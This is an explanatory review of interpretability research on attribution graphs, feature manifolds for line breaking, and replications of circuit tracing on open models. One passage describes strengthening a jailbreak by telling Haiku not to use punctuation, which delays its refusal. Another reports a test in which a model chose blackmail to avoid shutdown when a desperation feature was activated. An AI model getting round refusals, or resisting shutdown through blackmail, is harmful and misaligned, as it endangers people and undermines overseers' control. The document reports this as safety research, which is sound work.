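Researchers might have guessed the Dallas result, but the graph for a rhyming couplet contradicted the team's expectations. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the second line had begun. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

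When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and activated one for "green" at each token in turn, which affected the final word only at the line break. The "rabbit" features also influenced the middle of the line by promoting the word "like" in the comparison leading up to the rhyme. In a random sample of 25 other poems, activating a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made Haiku end the line with that word 70 percent of the time.

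This is strong evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme, because changing features at one token altered a word several tokens later and the text leading up to it. But the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the transcoder lacked the right features or Haiku had not planned.

Another case concerned how Haiku avoids making up facts. If a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answers "Basketball". If the user asks about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, Haiku apologizes and says it cannot find a record of him. The graphs suggest that Haiku declines by default because features that respond to the chat format directly activate features for being unable to answer. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which inhibit the features for being unable to answer.

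When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Inhibiting those features on the Jordan prompt sometimes made Haiku respond as if it were unsure. Contrary to the team's expectation, activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt did not make Haiku decline to answer. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations, which suggests that the circuit is only part of the mechanism.

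The same circuit helps explain a mistake that Haiku makes without any intervention. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper by other people. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because Karpathy's name was familiar. When the team inhibited these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer.

Haiku's descriptions of its own calculations can be wrong even when its answers are right. It correctly gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. When asked how, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The graph instead shows two parallel paths that combine to give 95. One estimates that the sum is around 92, while the other uses a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 to find that the sum ends in 5.

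Inhibiting the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, altering only the last digit. This fits the two-path account. Inhibiting the features for the final 9 gave 91, which has no obvious explanation.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that did not look like arithmetic, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998. A single graph could not have shown that the feature works in such different settings.

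In a harder problem, Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. It cannot calculate this cosine directly. When the user suggested that the final answer was 4, Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. The graph shows that it got this number by dividing 4 by 5. When the team changed the suggestion, Haiku's written reasoning consistently led to the new answer. In a similar problem that Haiku could solve, involving the square root of 0.64, its answer stayed correct whatever the user suggested. Changing the suggestion doesn't require looking inside the model, so the graph's main contribution was to reveal the hidden division. The team had also guessed in advance what it might find.

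One graph led the team to predict that rewording a prompt would strengthen a jailbreak. In the original, partly successful jailbreak, Haiku began to comply with a dangerous request and refused only at the start of its next sentence. Features for the beginning of a sentence seemed to help trigger the refusal, so the team added an instruction not to use punctuation, which made the jailbreak somewhat more effective. A careful reader of the transcript might have had the same idea without the graph. Further tests suggested that the instruction worked mainly by changing attention, which the graph does not cover.

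### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is informal, and the published cases all come from the successful quarter. Even in those cases, the researchers describe only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. The cases are good evidence that particular mechanisms exist in a production model, but they cover little of its behavior.

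The method also takes a lot of computing time to set up, but analyzing a graph afterward is fairly quick. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features for an open model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,844 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. When a graph is readable, an experienced researcher can usually understand its overall structure within one or two hours, although testing it takes longer.

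Because the method copies attention patterns from the original model, it cannot explain why a head attends to one word and not another. One test prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one. Ameisen and colleagues note that older methods had explained this kind of copying in much simpler models, so in this respect their method was a step backward. Similarly, when Haiku chooses the year World War II ended from three options, the graph traces its answer to the letter B but does not show how it identified 1945 as correct.

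Error nodes hide other steps. They affect later features but have no incoming edges, and researchers cannot interpret them. Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the team could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

The graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature can matter because something has suppressed it. To find the features that Michael Jordan's name suppresses, the researchers had to compare the prompt about Jordan with the one about Batkin. They don't have a general way to pick out the relevant features from the tens of millions that are inactive.

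Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became narrower as the transcoder grew, which had also happened with the larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. Supernodes compensate for this on a single prompt, but they make it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

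Labels can also be wrong. While studying addition, the team at first mislabeled the feature for adding 6 and 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. They found the mistake by checking the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Researchers cannot test features for harmful requests or unfamiliar people on every possible input.

### From one prompt to all prompts

Each graph applies to a single prompt because its attention patterns and error nodes come from that prompt. A complete account would need *global weights*, which hold for any input. A CLT provides a simple version of these weights, which includes only the part of each virtual weight that runs directly through the residual stream without attention.

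These weights were hard to read, largely because of interference. In the 18-layer model, a feature that promotes the names of games had many unrelated concepts among its strongest connections. Even among the model's largest positive weights, a significant share connected features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Features also often influence each other through attention, which the simple weights do not capture.

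To reduce interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = V × average(a_s × a_t) / average(a_t)

Here V is the original weight, and a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target. After this adjustment, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense. But it also made some extremely small weights look important, and it handles inhibition badly. If one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero.

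Global weights worked best within a narrow subject. Among features active on two-digit addition, most connections were interpretable. Features for numbers ending in 5 received input from features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and similar sums. The connections described a method for addition in general, which is closer to the ambitious goal than a graph of one sum is.

### Whether the replacement works like the original

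A transcoder could reproduce every MLP output on its training data and still compute those outputs differently from the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues use the term *mechanistic faithfulness* for how closely the replacement model's mechanisms match the original's. They measured it by making the same changes in both models and comparing the results.

On a sample of 20 prompts, researchers ablated the features in each graph one at a time and recorded the effects on later features. The effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graphs implied, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which features affect which others, although the test ignored whether an effect was positive or negative.

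A broader test compared the whole internal state of the two models after a change. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew substantially over further layers, much more in the size of the effects than in their direction. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size, contrary to the usual hope that they would be more accurate.

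The cross-layer design may cause some of the mismatch. For a prompt asking which country has Copenhagen as its capital, a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph reduced this to a few direct connections, with an average path length of 2.3 instead of 3.7. The CLT graph is easier to read, but if the features do reinforce one another in the original model, it misrepresents how the answer forms.

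Researchers have since reproduced this kind of error in small artificial systems. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example of a transcoder that learns a different mechanism from the one it replaces, and *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports that CLTs can turn a circuit with several steps into a sum of one-step circuits. The interventions on Haiku are still good evidence for the broad steps, such as the one from Dallas to Texas, but much weaker evidence for the exact connections, especially since the researchers usually changed several features together and picked the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

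### Later repairs

Anthropic worked on attention first. In April 2025, an update in Transformer Circuits Thread described multitoken transcoders, which imitate attention layers in roughly the way that ordinary transcoders imitate MLPs. But their errors built up across layers, and that July Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used another approach. Their method splits a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features:

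score = sum over all pairs of q_i × k_j × M_ij, plus terms for biases and errors

Here q_i is the activation of feature i at the current position, k_j is the activation of feature j at the earlier position, and M_ij depends on the head's weights. With 200 active features at each position, a single score has 40,000 such terms, and researchers examine the largest ones.

This explained the "Aunt Sally" prompt. The heads that copied "Sally" were matching features for names in general and for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of the relevant heads, which made up between 3 and 10 percent of all heads. Haiku then stopped copying "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. Other heads seem to compensate when researchers change only a few. When the team froze attention in the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer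 than half as many.

On the World War II question, the heads attended to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. Moving those features to another option changed Haiku's answer. Kamath and colleagues still could not explain how Haiku recognized 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from the question.

The new method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attended to "banana" if the color matched, and others did so if it did not match. Haiku did not seem to recall the color of a banana and compare it with yellow. When the team replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the inputs to these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

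A signal can take an enormous number of routes through successive heads between distant layers, so the team needed features at every layer to identify the heads responsible for an edge. To get these, they used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of a CLT. The drawback was that the effects of features through MLPs were no longer linear, which made the edges harder to interpret and possibly more specific to one prompt.

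By 2026, Anthropic's researchers were also finding that a head's role on one prompt could be a poor guide to its general role. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) examined Haiku's heads on a broad range of text. The head that had selected the answer about World War II also retrieved relevant content in dialogues and other texts, and none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. Another head, which helps measure line length, also links the parts of long words and years that Haiku's tokenizer splits. For example, 1776 becomes "1" and "776". The head attends strongly to the first part of a year only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither its attention patterns nor its feature pairs had revealed.

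Transcoders can divide an MLP into mostly understandable features. For attention layers, Luger and colleagues write, "We don't know how to do the analogous thing". A head may do several unrelated jobs or share one job with other heads, and some jobs may be too complex to describe with a few directions. Attention therefore remains a gap in the method, although researchers can now investigate it case by case.

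Progress on global weights has been more modest. Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates* used the adjusted weights to distinguish features that respond to similar text. For example, two features responded to the word "green", but one led mainly to features for the numerical color codes used in programming. Inhibiting that feature did not change Haiku's answer about the color of grass, while inhibiting the other changed the answer to "Red".

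The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7, a much newer model, to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to be the one that did. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only texts that activated the features, and 0.355 when it also saw the features' connections and strongest output words. The connections helped, but not nearly enough to identify the right feature reliably.

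The same update applied this approach to Claude Haiku 4.5, in a test where an AI system could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, and it was the only one that made the model choose blackmail when the researchers activated it. This extends one part of the method to a newer model, but it is not a full attribution graph.

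Most of the detailed evidence still comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was Anthropic's lightweight model at release and was more than two years old by December 2026. An August 2025 report on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, already called it "a then-frontier language model". Luger and colleagues were still studying its attention heads in May 2026, but most other Transformer Circuits Thread posts that year were about different methods, such as training Claude to translate its activations into ordinary language.

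## How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line

Attribution graphs explain one prompt at a time, but a study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku describes a mechanism that works across many texts. It is the strongest candidate so far for a nearly complete mechanism in a production model. Old emails, court rulings and source code often have a fixed line width, with a break before any word that would run past it. A language model receives only tokens, without character counts, so it has to work out for itself how full each line is.

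In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

In the main example, the earlier lines imply a limit of 50 characters, and the current line has reached 42. If the next word is "tin", adding it and the space before it brings the line to 46, so Haiku writes the word. If the next word is "aluminum", the line would reach 51, so Haiku starts a new one. The decision therefore depends on the current count, the line width and the length of a word Haiku has not yet written.

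### A count stored as a curve

An attribution graph for the "aluminum" prompt contained features that responded to particular ranges of the character count. The team searched a dictionary of 10 million features for more and found ten that together cover the whole range. For instance, one responds to counts of roughly 35 to 55 and another to roughly 45 to 65. Usually two or three are active at once, and their relative strengths give a finer estimate than any one alone.

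This overlap suggested that the features were pieces of something continuous. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a winding curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variance. Position along the curve gives the count. Researchers use the term *feature manifold* for a shape on which position represents the value of a concept.

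A curve that winds through a few dimensions keeps neighboring counts distinct while taking up a modest amount of the residual stream. On a straight line, 150 counts would either sit too close together to tell apart or stretch over an enormous range of values. Giving each count its own dimension would take up too much of the residual stream. Haiku can also rotate a curve, which is how it compares the count with the line width.

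### Building the count

Haiku's embedding already represents how many characters each token has. Attention heads in the first two layers combine these lengths, although no single head adds them up exactly. Each of the important heads in the first layer attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Since a token averages about four characters, this gives the head two rough estimates:

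estimate while the head attends to the line break = s × 4 characters

estimate once it no longer attends to the line break = (s + r) × 4 characters

Here s is the number of tokens for which the head attends only to the break, and r is the number of recent tokens it can cover. With s = 4 and r = 8, which are approximately the values for one of the heads, the estimates are 16 and 48 characters. The head then adjusts its estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

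The heads have different values of s and r, so their sum is much more precise than any one head's estimate. The sum also produces the curve, because each first-layer head's output lies almost along a straight line. The five main heads in the first layer explained 93 percent of the variance in the count, and eleven heads in the first two layers explained 97 percent. Gurnee and colleagues found this the most complicated part of the mechanism.

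### Comparing the count with the line width

At each line break, Haiku stores the width of the line that has just ended on a second, similar curve. Attention heads that the team calls *boundary heads* compare the two. A head decides how much to attend to an earlier line break by computing a score:

score = (W_Q c_i) · (W_K w_k)

Here c_i is the vector for a current count of i, w_k is the vector for a line width of k, and W_Q and W_K are the head's learned weights. In the residual stream, the vectors for a count and a width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but their cosine similarity is still only about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues report that the boundary head's weights rotate the curves until they almost coincide, with a maximum similarity of about 1. The match is slightly offset, so each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the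 previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width.

A single boundary head can respond in much the same way to 5 remaining characters as to 17, so Haiku uses several heads with different offsets. Their combined output distinguishes all the values in the relevant range. In the "aluminum" example, the count is 42 and the width is 50, so the combined output should represent about 8 remaining characters.

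### Deciding whether the word fits

In its later layers, Haiku combines the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write. The two quantities vary along perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. In the example, the word needs 9 characters and only 8 remain, so the case falls on the line-break side.

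The attribution graph shows the same step in terms of features. Features for "aluminum" and for the approaching limit activate a feature for words that would not fit, which makes a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Other features suppress the break when a word only just fits. A boundary calculated from average activations predicted breaks in real text with a score of 0.91, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Some of the error came from cases where Haiku predicted a different word from the one that followed.

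### Interventions and an illusion

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues ablated its main dimensions in one early layer. This had a large effect on Haiku's predictions only when the next token was a line break. They then changed the count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt:

new activation = original activation − average for a count of 42 + average for a count of c

They did this in three early layers for the last two tokens, trying a range of values for c. Changing the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. In a similar experiment on the remaining space, they needed to change only two dimensions.

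The team also tested Haiku with a kind of optical illusion. In other kinds of text, some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@". Programmers' records of code changes use this marker, and a line's count may sensibly restart after it. If the heads treat "@@" as a starting point, inserting it in ordinary prose should disrupt the count. When the team inserted it in the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to "@@" as well as to the previous break, and Haiku no longer predicted the line break correctly.

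Almost any odd insertion might disrupt a model's predictions, so the team tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs moderately lowered the line break's probability from its original 0.79, but the break usually remained the top prediction. A few pairs, mostly ones common in code such as ">>" and "}}", had a much larger effect, and the counting heads also attended to many of these. The illusion also worked when the team asked Haiku directly which of two pieces of text was shorter.

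This comes close to the kind of prediction both camps accept as progress. The team learned which characters to try, and why they would work, by studying the heads, though someone could have found the effect by trying random characters. The interventions also show that Haiku uses its representations of the count and the remaining space, but the evidence for exactly how the heads build the count, and for the final boundary, comes mainly from weights and average activations. Gurnee and colleagues also did not test whether line breaking survives when everything outside the proposed mechanism is disabled, the kind of test Gao and colleagues ran on their small models.

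### Why the curve is simpler than the features

Researchers can also describe this mechanism as a list of features and connections, but that description is longer. If ten features represented the count and another ten the line width, researchers would have to explain 100 connections between them for each boundary head. The geometric account replaces these with the single statement that the head rotates one curve so that each count matches a slightly larger width. A description that stops at the features may be true, but it is needlessly complicated, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax".

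The team still needed features to find the curve. They had first tried to understand line breaking without them and made little progress, because they did not know which quantities Haiku represented or where. For example, they had not expected Haiku to store the line width only at line breaks. The features showed the team where to look, although dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks until the team tested them on text with controlled widths.

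Other concepts may have the same kind of structure. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curves and surfaces for years, temperatures, colors and days of the week in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on one layer and found that the number of features needed to reconstruct each shape was well above the number of dimensions the shape occupied. Some of the features for years responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

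A sparse autoencoder can therefore preserve a curve while splitting it across many features, none of which shows the whole curve. Bhalla and colleagues think this may explain some of the method's known problems. Two training runs could divide the same curve at different places, and turning up a single feature could push the activations off the curve instead of along it. The character count in Haiku seems to be an easier case, since dictionaries of different sizes divided it in similar ways.

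Researchers who look only for separate features can thus find the right parts and still miss a simpler explanation. Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover the shapes by grouping features by whether they tend to be active together or exclude each other. They recovered known structures, such as those for color and temperature, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They describe the approach as unreliable, and as a workaround until someone develops a method for finding such shapes directly.

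### Counting in other models

Several teams have looked for the same mechanism in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested models from five families on text wrapped at 150 characters. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters predicted 77.9 percent of the line breaks correctly, while the GPT-2 models predicted 12 to 20 percent. Size was not the main reason for the gap, because a Pythia model with 410 million parameters scored 63.8 percent, far above the largest GPT-2.

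The models that did well also represented the count along a smooth curve, but the curve was clearest at later layers than in Haiku and lay mostly in three dimensions, compared with six in Haiku. In the best models, the curve made one turn over about 155 characters. That is close to the width T-Tech chose, so the shape may partly reflect the range of counts in the test. T-Tech did not intervene on the models, so its results are evidence for the representation but not for the rest of the mechanism.

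In November 2026, Todd, Haklay and colleagues published a stronger test in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They found a similar coil in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Ablating the coil's three dimensions greatly increased the model's line-break errors, while ablating three random dimensions had almost no effect. They then trained the model to bring its internal counts closer to a perfect coil, without training it on where to put line breaks. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task.

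This suggests that an account of a mechanism can be accurate enough to guide repairs. But when Todd and colleagues copied only the improved coil into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from changes outside the three dimensions they had targeted. At least in Llama, the coil is part of the mechanism, but improving it alone barely helps the model count.

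In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra found a related gap in two models with about 30 billion parameters. When the models miscounted, the correct count could still be read from their activations, so missing information did not cause the errors.

The comparison step also appears in a much larger model. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences of a given length. They found three attention heads whose output grew as the end approached. When the model continued a series of equally long strings, the same heads compared the current position with the expected length using two aligned curves, as in Haiku. Replacing the stored length with a shorter one made the model predict an earlier end to the next string.

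Dunefsky and colleagues then searched ordinary text for places where these heads seemed to be counting down, and found examples in DNA sequences, tweets, table cells and haikus. They selected the most interesting cases by hand and did not run interventions on most of them, so the range of uses is less certain than the mechanism itself. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the Haiku study, so this is a useful extension of it but not an independent replication.

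Some ordered quantities don't form a neat curve. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models' representations of bracket nesting depth and table column number each varied mostly along one dimension. Representations of code indentation took two or three dimensions, and those of the size of numbers in text took four or five, with no clear order. They tested whether these dimensions contained the information but did not test whether the models relied on them.

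### How complete the account is

Gurnee and colleagues explain every main stage of line breaking, but their account of several stages is approximate. They left the MLPs out of their account of counting because attention heads had about four times as much effect on the count. They did not work out how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines, or what it does when the widths vary. They also did not explain how it handles words made of several tokens or chooses between possible next words of different lengths. They explain the choice of "aluminum" only by a feature that promotes the word.

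The team describes the geometric approach as "expensive in researcher time" but does not say how many hours it took. The approach also depended on a favorable task. Researchers can calculate the correct character count for any text, change it at will and check the model's internal count against it. Haiku is good at the task, which the team thinks may be why the mechanism is so clean. Even very small models can break lines correctly if they have enough context, so the task does not require the abilities that set frontier models apart.

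That makes line breaking weak evidence about reasoning or goals. A model's intention to deceive, if it has one, has no known scale from 1 to 150, and nobody can label it correctly in thousands of examples. Gurnee and colleagues expect the geometric approach to be difficult for concepts that are hard to describe with a number. The countdown heads in Llama show that a mechanism found in one narrow task can serve others, but all known examples involve tracking a length or position.

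## Circuit tracing repeated on open-weight models

Only Anthropic can check the Haiku results directly, because the company has not released the model's weights. Other researchers can apply the method to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship program made this much easier by building circuit-tracer, a free software library, with Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the library in late May. The first version supported two small models, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion).

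The library turns a single prompt into an attribution graph. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that the library saves memory by leaving much of each transcoder on disk until it is needed, so a free online computer can handle Gemma 2. Neuronpedia's web interface lets people who don't program make the same graphs, label features and change their strength. By August 2025, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

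### Who rebuilt the method

That month, researchers from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint report on the state of circuit research. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had written its own open library, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, had built a private version. The joint report describes the resulting graphs as generally sensible, though some pieces were missing and nobody could interpret some parts. In many cases, error nodes blocked the steps that researchers most wanted to trace. The behaviors were also less interesting than Haiku's, because small models can do less.

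Much of the work on open models is not fully independent of Anthropic. Lindsey and Ameisen, who led the original studies, co-wrote the circuit-tracer paper, and Hanna and Piotrowski worked on it as Anthropic fellows. The separate code from EleutherAI and Goodfire is therefore better evidence that outsiders can make the method work.

Drawing a graph requires a transcoder for every MLP in the model, so people can only study models for which these transcoders are available. The main public sets are either cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), the kind Anthropic used for Haiku, or *per-layer transcoders*, whose features write only to the layer they read from.

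| Model | Parameters | Kind of transcoder | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | Per-layer | Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | Cross-layer | Two sets of different sizes, with circuit-tracer |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | Per-layer and cross-layer | One set of each, with circuit-tracer |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B | Per-layer | One set per model, with circuit-tracer |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B (five sizes) | Per-layer | Gemma Scope 2, from Google DeepMind |
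| Gemma 3 | 270M and 1B | Cross-layer | Gemma Scope 2, from Google DeepMind |

Researchers can also train their own transcoders, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) did for the 4-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 3. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) evaluated how chat models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, but most of those models had closed weights or no compatible transcoders, so its graphs came from three small open models. One of these, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, also lacked transcoders, so the paper used a Qwen 3 model of similar size in its place.

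The early open tools also copied attention patterns from the original model without explaining them, just as Anthropic's first graphs did. Neuronpedia has since added a version that includes attention, built by another research group, OpenMOSS.

### Rerunning the method

Researchers use "replication" for three achievements: rerunning the method with similar quality scores, finding the same mechanism in another model, and recovering a mechanism already found by other means. Rerunning the method is the easiest. For example, *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders, and its transcoders for GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 explained about 70 to 80 percent of the variance in MLP outputs, similar to existing transcoders.

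CLT-Forge also reports two scores for the graphs. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the model's output that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. The *completeness score* is more lenient. It measures the share of each node's direct inputs that comes from tokens and features rather than errors, and gives more weight to important nodes. CLT-Forge reached a completeness score of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8, which means that about a fifth of the influence on the output still started in error nodes. Neither score measures whether the model computes its answer in the way the graph shows.

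### The same mechanism in another model

The clearest success is the Dallas example. Hanna and colleagues made a graph of Gemma 2 with a CLT of 2.5 million features and found Texas features between Dallas and Austin, as in Haiku. A similar prompt about Oakland activated California features. Multiplying the Texas features by −4 and setting the California features to 10 times their original value lowered the probability of "Austin" from 44.1 percent to 8.7 percent and made "Sacramento" the most likely answer, at 30.3 percent.

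This is good evidence that a model from another company also works out the state before naming its capital. The exact percentages are less informative, because the experiments changed the features by far more than they normally vary, as the Haiku experiments did.

The results on planning were more mixed. Haiku can choose a rhyme before it starts a line of verse and then write toward it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a model as planning only if its representation of a future word both caused it to write that word (forward planning) and shaped the words leading up to it (backward planning).

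In the simplest test, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" and must write "an" before "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably wrote "an", choosing it in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it. The two smallest models always chose "a". Graphs of the largest model showed accountant features activating features that promote "an".

When Hanna and Ameisen switched off such features, models that had correctly chosen "an" became less likely to do so. Multiplying the features by five made "an" more likely where models had failed to choose it. The accountant features might have promoted "an" directly, without planning, because their directions happened to overlap with the direction for "an". To test this, they repeated the changes with all the other features frozen. The effects were much weaker, so the intermediate features matter.

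To study rhyming, the researchers gave the models the first lines of 985 couplets. The largest model produced a rhyme about 60 percent of the time. In the larger models, features at the end of the first line represented its sound. Near the end of the second line, other features made the model attend back to that point and retrieve the sound. Replacing the sound features with those of another rhyme made the larger models use the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time.

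That shows forward planning. To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen compared the second lines that the models wrote with and without the replaced features. They removed the last word of each line and had the models complete the lines while steering them toward the new rhyme. The models reached that rhyme about equally often from both sets of lines, so they had apparently not chosen the earlier words to lead up to it.

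These results don't contradict the Haiku findings, because Haiku is a more capable model and Hanna and Ameisen saw hints of backward planning that increased with model size. For example, the largest Qwen model sometimes activated a feature for "night" before writing "in the night". The researchers' automatic rule for finding rhyme features also missed many, which may have weakened the replacements. Still, the Qwen models often rhymed without the long-range planning seen in Haiku, so researchers cannot assume that two models with the same ability use the same mechanism.

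### Recovering a known mechanism

Researchers can check circuit tracing against a mechanism they already understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 11. In 2023, Hanna and two other researchers had found MLP neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones, depending on the starting year.

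Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features, of which 79 were active on average. It made a graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the features that most influenced the ten most likely answers. It then varied the starting year and measured how strongly each feature promoted every possible ending.

The method recovered part of the mechanism. One feature promoted endings above about 15 and suppressed those below, which fits a war that began in 1711. But some of the most influential features depended little on the starting year. One could promote 62 as an ending even when the starting year was 90. Others worked only over a narrow range, including one that responded only when the starting year was 11. Another fairly influential feature promoted small numbers over large ones.

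Goodfire also found a feature nobody had been looking for, which promoted even endings after odd starting years and, in ordinary text, was active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". The company presents the results as a success for the method because it found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the 2023 study. The results are weaker evidence that the graph recovers the known mechanism, because many narrow features look more like entries in a table than like a general comparison of two numbers. Goodfire notes that selecting features from many prompts instead of one might have given a cleaner picture.

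Addition shows a similar problem. Other researchers had found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, much like the small network that adds by rotation. According to Neuronpedia's joint report, attribution graphs of addition instead show features for particular combinations of numbers. The transcoders preserve the information but split the helix into separate features.

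Since each graph covers only one prompt, some researchers now combine graphs to get a more general account. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) traced how four sizes of Qwen 3 store and retrieve information. It kept the 50 to 200 features that recurred across many prompts and compared the effect of changing them with that of changing random features in the same layers. This gives a better idea of which features matter generally, but the paper includes only cases where the model succeeded.

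### When a transcoder skips a step

CLTs can do well on the standard scores and still leave out a step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a hand-built network. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each either 1 or −1, and it has to decide whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer compares the two pairs:

e = max(0, a − b − 1)

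f = max(0, b − a − 1)

g = max(0, c − d − 1)

h = max(0, d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. The second layer then combines the results:

i = max(0, e + f + g + h − 1)

This gives 1 only if both pairs differ. The team trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, and it reproduced every output perfectly without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table. Four first-layer features each activated for one of the four inputs that give 1, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output.

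A graph based on this transcoder would show the inputs leading directly to the answer. In the real network, the answer depends on e, f, g and h, and removing the second-layer neuron makes the answer disappear. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network kept both steps, since its first-layer features cannot write to the second layer's output.

Training rewards the shortcut because of how it penalizes active features. The usual penalty for a cross-layer feature is proportional to

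activation × √(|d_1|² + |d_2|² + … + |d_N|²)

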